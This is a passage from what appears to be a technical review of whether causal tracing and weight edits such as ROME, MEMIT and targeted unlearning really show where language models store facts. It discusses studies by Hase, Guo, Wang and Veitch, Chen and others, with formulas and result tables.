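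The best evidence that planted tests are informative comes from Chang and colleagues, whose learned masks did best both at finding planted sentences and at erasing text the models had memorised naturally. The comparison covered only five methods and word-for-word recitation. A fact such as the Eiffel Tower's city is different, because a model is trained on many wordings of it and has to produce it in new ones. Boglioni and colleagues themselves doubt that ordinary models always store memories in a few places, and suggest that developers who train on sensitive data confine it to chosen weights from the start.

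## Whether editing the flagged parameters confirms the location

Researchers have often tried to confirm the location of a fact or behaviour by editing the flagged parameters. If the model's behaviour changes as intended, they infer that the fact or behaviour was located there. This inference assumes that the same edit would have failed on other parameters, but experiments since 2023 have found many cases in which it works elsewhere too.

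### Causal tracing and rank-one editing

Meng and colleagues relied on this inference in 2022. Their localisation method, causal tracing, adds noise to the subject's name and then restores one internal vector at a time. A vector's tracing effect is how much restoring it raises the probability of the right answer. At the last token of the subject's name, restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL raised the probability by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers no longer raised the probability when they held the later MLPs at their noisy values. They therefore proposed that the middle MLPs look up facts about the subject.

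They tested this with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats an MLP's output matrix W as a memory. A key vector k, the neuron activations at the subject's last token, retrieves a value vector Wk. ROME averages k over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name. It then uses gradient descent to find an output v that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing the model's idea of what kind of thing the subject is. Finally it writes v into the matrix:

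W_new = W + (v − Wk)·(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Vectors are columns here, and C records which keys are common in ordinary text, so that the update disturbs them as little as possible. Suppose C and W are both [1 0; 0 1], k is (1, 0) and v is (0, 3). The new matrix is [0 0; 3 1], which maps k to v and still maps the unrelated key (0, 1) to itself.

In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one for nearly all CounterFact edits, and for 96.4% of reworded prompts. For neighbouring subjects, the true answer remained more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalised best at layer 18, close to the layer where restoring a vector had the most effect. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence of an accurate understanding "not only of where factual associations are stored, but also how".

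ROME can succeed in a matrix that never held the old fact, which is a reason to doubt that a successful edit confirms the location. Its formula makes W_new map k to v whatever W contained before, and gradient descent has already optimised v so that the later layers produce the new answer.

### Edit success and tracing scores, fact by fact

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. Two averages can both peak in the middle layers even if, for any single fact, the tracing result is no guide to where an edit will work. Hase and colleagues made the comparison for each fact separately. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly, traced each one, and edited it with ROME at nine different layers, one at a time. They measured the success of an edit by

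(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises p from 0.02 to 0.97 scores 0.97.

For many facts, tracing pointed to layers (such as 16 to 20) outside the range that researchers normally edit. Editing layer 6 still gave an average score of 0.99. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative at that layer (−0.13) and close to zero at most others. Hase and colleagues then calculated how much of the variance in edit success they could predict.

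| Information used | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The choice of layer explains 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result explains another 0.1 percentage points. The 94.7% is probably due largely to the last layer, since ROME averaged above 96% at every other layer tested. Such high scores also leave little variation for tracing to explain. But the researchers got the same result when they scored edits on reworded prompts and neighbouring subjects, used GPT-2 XL or a second dataset, or replaced tracing with zeroing a layer's activations.

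Writing in a false answer is also a different task from the one tracing measures, so Hase and colleagues tried four others. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", these were:

- *Tracing reversal*: make the model give whatever answer it gave when the subject was noisy.
- *Fact erasure*: lower the probability of "Spain".
- *Fact amplification*: raise the probability of "Spain".
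- *Fact forcing*: raise the probability of "Spain" while the subject is noisy.

The experiments used ROME, a related method called MEMIT that spreads an edit over several layers, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Much of the variance was left to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 points. The only clear relation appeared with fine-tuning for fact forcing, where tracing added about 3 points. Fact forcing has little practical use, and it resembles tracing more than the other tasks do because it uses the same noisy input. Fact erasure is the most relevant of the four tasks for anyone who wants to remove knowledge, and tracing hardly helped there.

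Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They conclude that tracing doesn't show where to change the weights, but not that its results are wrong. Their experiments cover short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found a similar mismatch in models that fill in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Tracing and editing both favoured early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token, but the best layers for each only partly coincided, so Park and Jo chose where to edit by testing edits. Their work also shows that an edit can fail for reasons other than its location. Edits in these layers worked for one-token answers but deteriorated for longer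 ones. Performance largely recovered when they also used partly filled-in answers to compute the edit, in the same layer.

### How an edit can work through a dormant direction

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how an intervention can succeed in a place that the model doesn't use for the fact. Suppose an MLP has two activations, x and y, which are (1, 0) on the Eiffel Tower prompt and (−1, 0) on the Colosseum prompt. Later layers ignore x. They would respond to y by favouring "Paris", but y is 0 on both prompts, so it normally has no effect.

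A researcher now takes the Colosseum prompt and replaces the component of its activations along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the value from the Eiffel Tower prompt. The result is (0, 1). The difference in x between the prompts has changed y, so the model answers "Paris". The diagonal appears to carry the landmark's city, although x has no influence on the output and y contains no information about the landmark. Replacing both activations in full reveals the problem, because the result is (1, 0), where y is still 0 and the answer doesn't change.

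Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in real language models, including for factual recall. They also showed that changing activations along one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit of the weights. ROME could therefore work by activating a dormant direction, even if the matrix doesn't store the fact. This would explain Hase and colleagues' result, but it doesn't establish how many ROME edits work this way. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) similarly reports that interventions trained to have a large effect can have a larger effect than replacing the whole internal state, so part of their effect is something the network doesn't produce by itself.

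### The best possible edit at a random location

A comparison with random locations can mislead if the editing method suits the flagged ones better. Wang and Veitch show this with an existing method for making a model more truthful. The method trains a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, selects the 16 heads whose activations best separate true from false answers, and adds a fixed vector to each head's output. On TruthfulQA, 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions, editing these heads worked far better than editing 16 random sets of the same size (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

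That looks like convincing evidence of localisation. But the same activations determined both which heads to choose and which vectors to add, so a random head may have done badly only because its vector was a poor one. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each location. They used an alignment objective called IPO, which raises the probability of a truthful answer relative to a false one until the improvement over the original model reaches a set margin. In each layer, their edit adds

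(a·o) · (sum of W_h·b_h over the chosen heads)

to the residual stream. Here o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, W_h is the part of the output matrix that belongs to head h, and training adjusts a and the vectors b_h. Keeping b_h at zero for every other head restricts the edit to the chosen location.

They multiplied a truthfulness score by an informativeness score so that evasive answers would not do well. Optimal edits at the 16 selected heads worked about as well as the same training applied to all heads, but optimal edits at random sets of 16 often did too. They then edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched the result of training all heads, and none of those five had high probe accuracy.

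The single-head edits are less local than their name suggests, because each edit can read from all 32 heads in the layer even when it writes through only one. The "full" training also changed only the attention output matrices, with a rank-one update in each layer. Truthfulness may be easier to steer from many places than a fact about one landmark, because it is a broad tendency. The heads selected by probing also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions.

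The argument against edit-based evidence doesn't depend on truthfulness being typical. A successful edit supports a location in proportion to

P(edit succeeds if the location is right) / P(edit succeeds if it is wrong)

If edits work at 5 of 24 random heads, the probability of success at a wrong head is about 0.21, so a successful edit multiplies the odds in favour of the flagged head by less than 5, even if editing the right head always works. ROME succeeds at nearly every layer of GPT-J, so its success at one layer multiplies the odds by close to 1. A study that edits only the flagged parameters doesn't measure how often the same edit would work elsewhere. More powerful editing methods are likely to succeed more often at the wrong location.

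### Old facts that survive the edit

Even a successful edit may leave the old fact in the model. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, made thousands of ROME and MEMIT edits in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each model and method, they trained a single mask that sets some of the weights in the edited matrix to zero. In GPT-2 XL, a mask that removed 10% of these weights made the model prefer the original answer again for 82% of the ROME edits not used in training. Across all models and both methods, the figure ranged from 68% to 82%.

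The mask is the same for every fact, so it can't supply the original answers, which must have survived somewhere in the model. They could be in other layers or in the rest of the edited matrix, and the experiment doesn't show which. Some of these answers also had a low probability before the edit, since the unedited GPT-2 XL gave the original answers an average probability of only 4.5%.

Changing the prompt can expose the same problem. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes edited models that return to the original answer in certain contexts. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), an edit changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English. The edited model also completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English", so the edit seems to have associated her name with that word without changing the fact the model encodes.

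### Editing the layers that look facts up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (ICML 2025) that localisation does help if researchers locate the right stage of recall. In their account, MLPs in the earlier layers look up facts about a subject and add them to the subject's vector, and later components extract the relevant fact and turn it into an answer. Methods that score components by their effect on the output tend to flag the extraction stage. Editing only that stage leaves the fact in the subject's vector, where the model can still extract it in another way.

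They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using CounterFact and a dataset of 1,567 athletes who each play one of three sports. For the athletes, they trained probes to read the sport from each layer and selected the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly, which were layer 2 to layer 7 or 8. For CounterFact, they selected the MLPs with the most influence on the extraction components.

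The alternatives were causal tracing, attribution patching, random components, random MLPs, all MLPs and the whole model. Attribution patching estimates causal effects from gradients, so it is the closest of these to a loss-based importance score. The sets chosen by localisation methods and the random sets had equal numbers of parameters. In each case Guo and colleagues trained only the selected parameters, with a loss that also protected other facts and general text.

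One task was to make the model forget that basketball players play basketball. The table gives its accuracy afterwards, which should be low in the first two columns and high in the last two.

| Parameters trained | Basketball players, original prompt | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
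| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

The multiple-choice questions show that the model could still identify most of the basketball players after attribution patching, even though the method looks perfect on the original prompt. Training the fact-lookup MLPs removed the knowledge in both formats, and training all the MLPs or the whole model nearly did too. Guessing among the four sports would give 25%, so the difference between 11.0% and 19.6% reflects how strongly the model avoids the answer "basketball" and doesn't show that more knowledge was removed. The random components are a poor comparison because training them barely worked even on the original prompt. Guo and colleagues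 trained them with the learning rate they had tuned for causal tracing.

The advantage was larger when the edits assigned 16 or 64 athletes to a wrong sport. On multiple-choice questions, models with edited fact-lookup MLPs gave the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than models edited with other localisation methods. On CounterFact, edits to the fact-lookup MLPs also carried over to multiple-choice questions better than every alternative, including edits to random MLPs. When the task was to move every player of one sport to golf, most selections of parameters did about equally well.

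Guo and colleagues also tested relearning by retraining the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes, then asking about the other half. One athlete's sport doesn't reveal another's, so a model can do well on the second half only if it kept some of the original knowledge. Accuracy rose to as much as 63% after edits based on causal tracing, but only to about 20% after fact-lookup edits. Guessing among three sports would give 33%, so the models with fact-lookup edits mostly kept giving false answers.

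This supports fact lookup over causal tracing, but it is only weak evidence that the fact-lookup MLPs are the only right place to edit. The paper's appendix describes random components, random MLPs, all MLPs and the whole model as "competitive" in the same test. The CounterFact version of the test is inconclusive because no edited model regained more than 7%.

Probing gave similar results. After edits based on causal tracing or attribution patching, a probe could still read the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly, while it was least readable after fact-lookup edits. However, the researchers had used probes to select the fact-lookup MLPs, so a change in what probes can read there is partly a result of how those MLPs were chosen.

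Another gap is that the random MLPs are not matched for depth with the athletes' fact-lookup MLPs, which are all in early layers. Changing an early layer affects everything after it, so an edit there could carry over to new formats even if the facts were not stored there. A depth-matched random choice would be hard to construct because the fact-lookup MLPs already include most of the early ones.

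### Locations that move during training

Another difficulty with edits that involve further training is that the important components can change during training. Chen and colleagues found such changes in fine-tuning experiments, and also tested whether locating components beforehand improves the result. They located 800 weight matrices for a task, then compared training only those with training all the matrices or a random 800 with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. The model had to learn the task and keep its ability to answer general science questions. On arithmetic, training either set of 800 worked better than training everything, but the located matrices had no substantial advantage over the random ones.

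They then tried unlearning on two tasks. Hazardous biology knowledge depends mostly on MLPs, while induction, the skill of completing a repeated pattern such as "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", depends mostly on attention. They measured forgetting as 1 minus accuracy on the task, and ability kept as accuracy on the science questions.

| Matrices trained | Biology, forgetting | Biology, ability kept | Induction, forgetting | Induction, ability kept |
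|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.685 | 0.467 | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Random | 0.716 | 0.441 | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Located | 0.736 | 0.457 | 0.955 | 0.367 |

Chen and colleagues argue that localisation seems to work for knowledge because components in MLPs move less during training than those in attention. The results are consistent with this but are weak evidence for it, because the located matrices beat the random ones by only 0.02 on biology.

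In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the whole model, then located the important components and used that selection for a new training run. This improved accuracy on arithmetic and the science questions. The method has little practical use because it requires a full training run first, but the result suggests that the components a task uses before fine-tuning are not always the best ones to train.

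Gradients might help anticipate the change. On arithmetic, the important connections changed least during training when Chen and colleagues located them with a gradient-based method. The total change was 1.27 on their scale, against 1.42 for a method that intervenes on connections directly and 1.55 for a learned mask. They describe this as "foresight". Final accuracy on arithmetic hardly differed, at 0.73, 0.71 and 0.74 respectively, although the gradient-based method did best on a second task, choosing the right pronoun. A smaller change also isn't the same as a correct prediction of where the components will move.

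A simpler explanation is that training follows the gradient, so parameters selected by their gradients should respond well to further training even if the model stores its existing knowledge elsewhere.

### Which conclusions are compatible

The results of Hase and colleagues and of Guo and colleagues answer different questions, though they look opposed. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing a particular fact shows where to edit it, and measured the result immediately after the edit. Guo and colleagues selected one group of layers for a whole set of facts and tested whether edits there lasted. Both found that the choice of layer matters but that causal tracing is a poor guide to it. Hase and colleagues advise editing early-to-middle MLPs whatever the tracing result for the individual fact.

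Wang and Veitch showed that edits in many places can control truthfulness, but some components may still matter more than others for that behaviour in the unedited model. They ran no relearning test, so an edit at a random head might be easier to undo than one where the model normally produces the behaviour. Causal and editable localisation can identify different places without either measurement being wrong. *Where Identity Lives* (2026), a study of removing people's identities from models that handle images and text, treats involvement in recall and editable storage as separate questions, and combines causal tracing with tests that transplant weights.

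An edit's durability is better evidence for a location than its immediate success, because fewer wrong locations should pass the test. In the basketball experiment, four of the six selections reduced accuracy on the original prompt to 0.2% or less. One of these, attribution patching, left most of the knowledge accessible, and the multiple-choice questions distinguished it from the other three. Durability still doesn't prove a location, since training the whole model can also produce a durable change, and the oracle comparison by Boglioni and colleagues lacked a random set of equal size. A more decisive experiment would compute the best edit for the flagged parameters and for several random sets matched in size and depth, then compare how well each edit survives new question formats and retraining.
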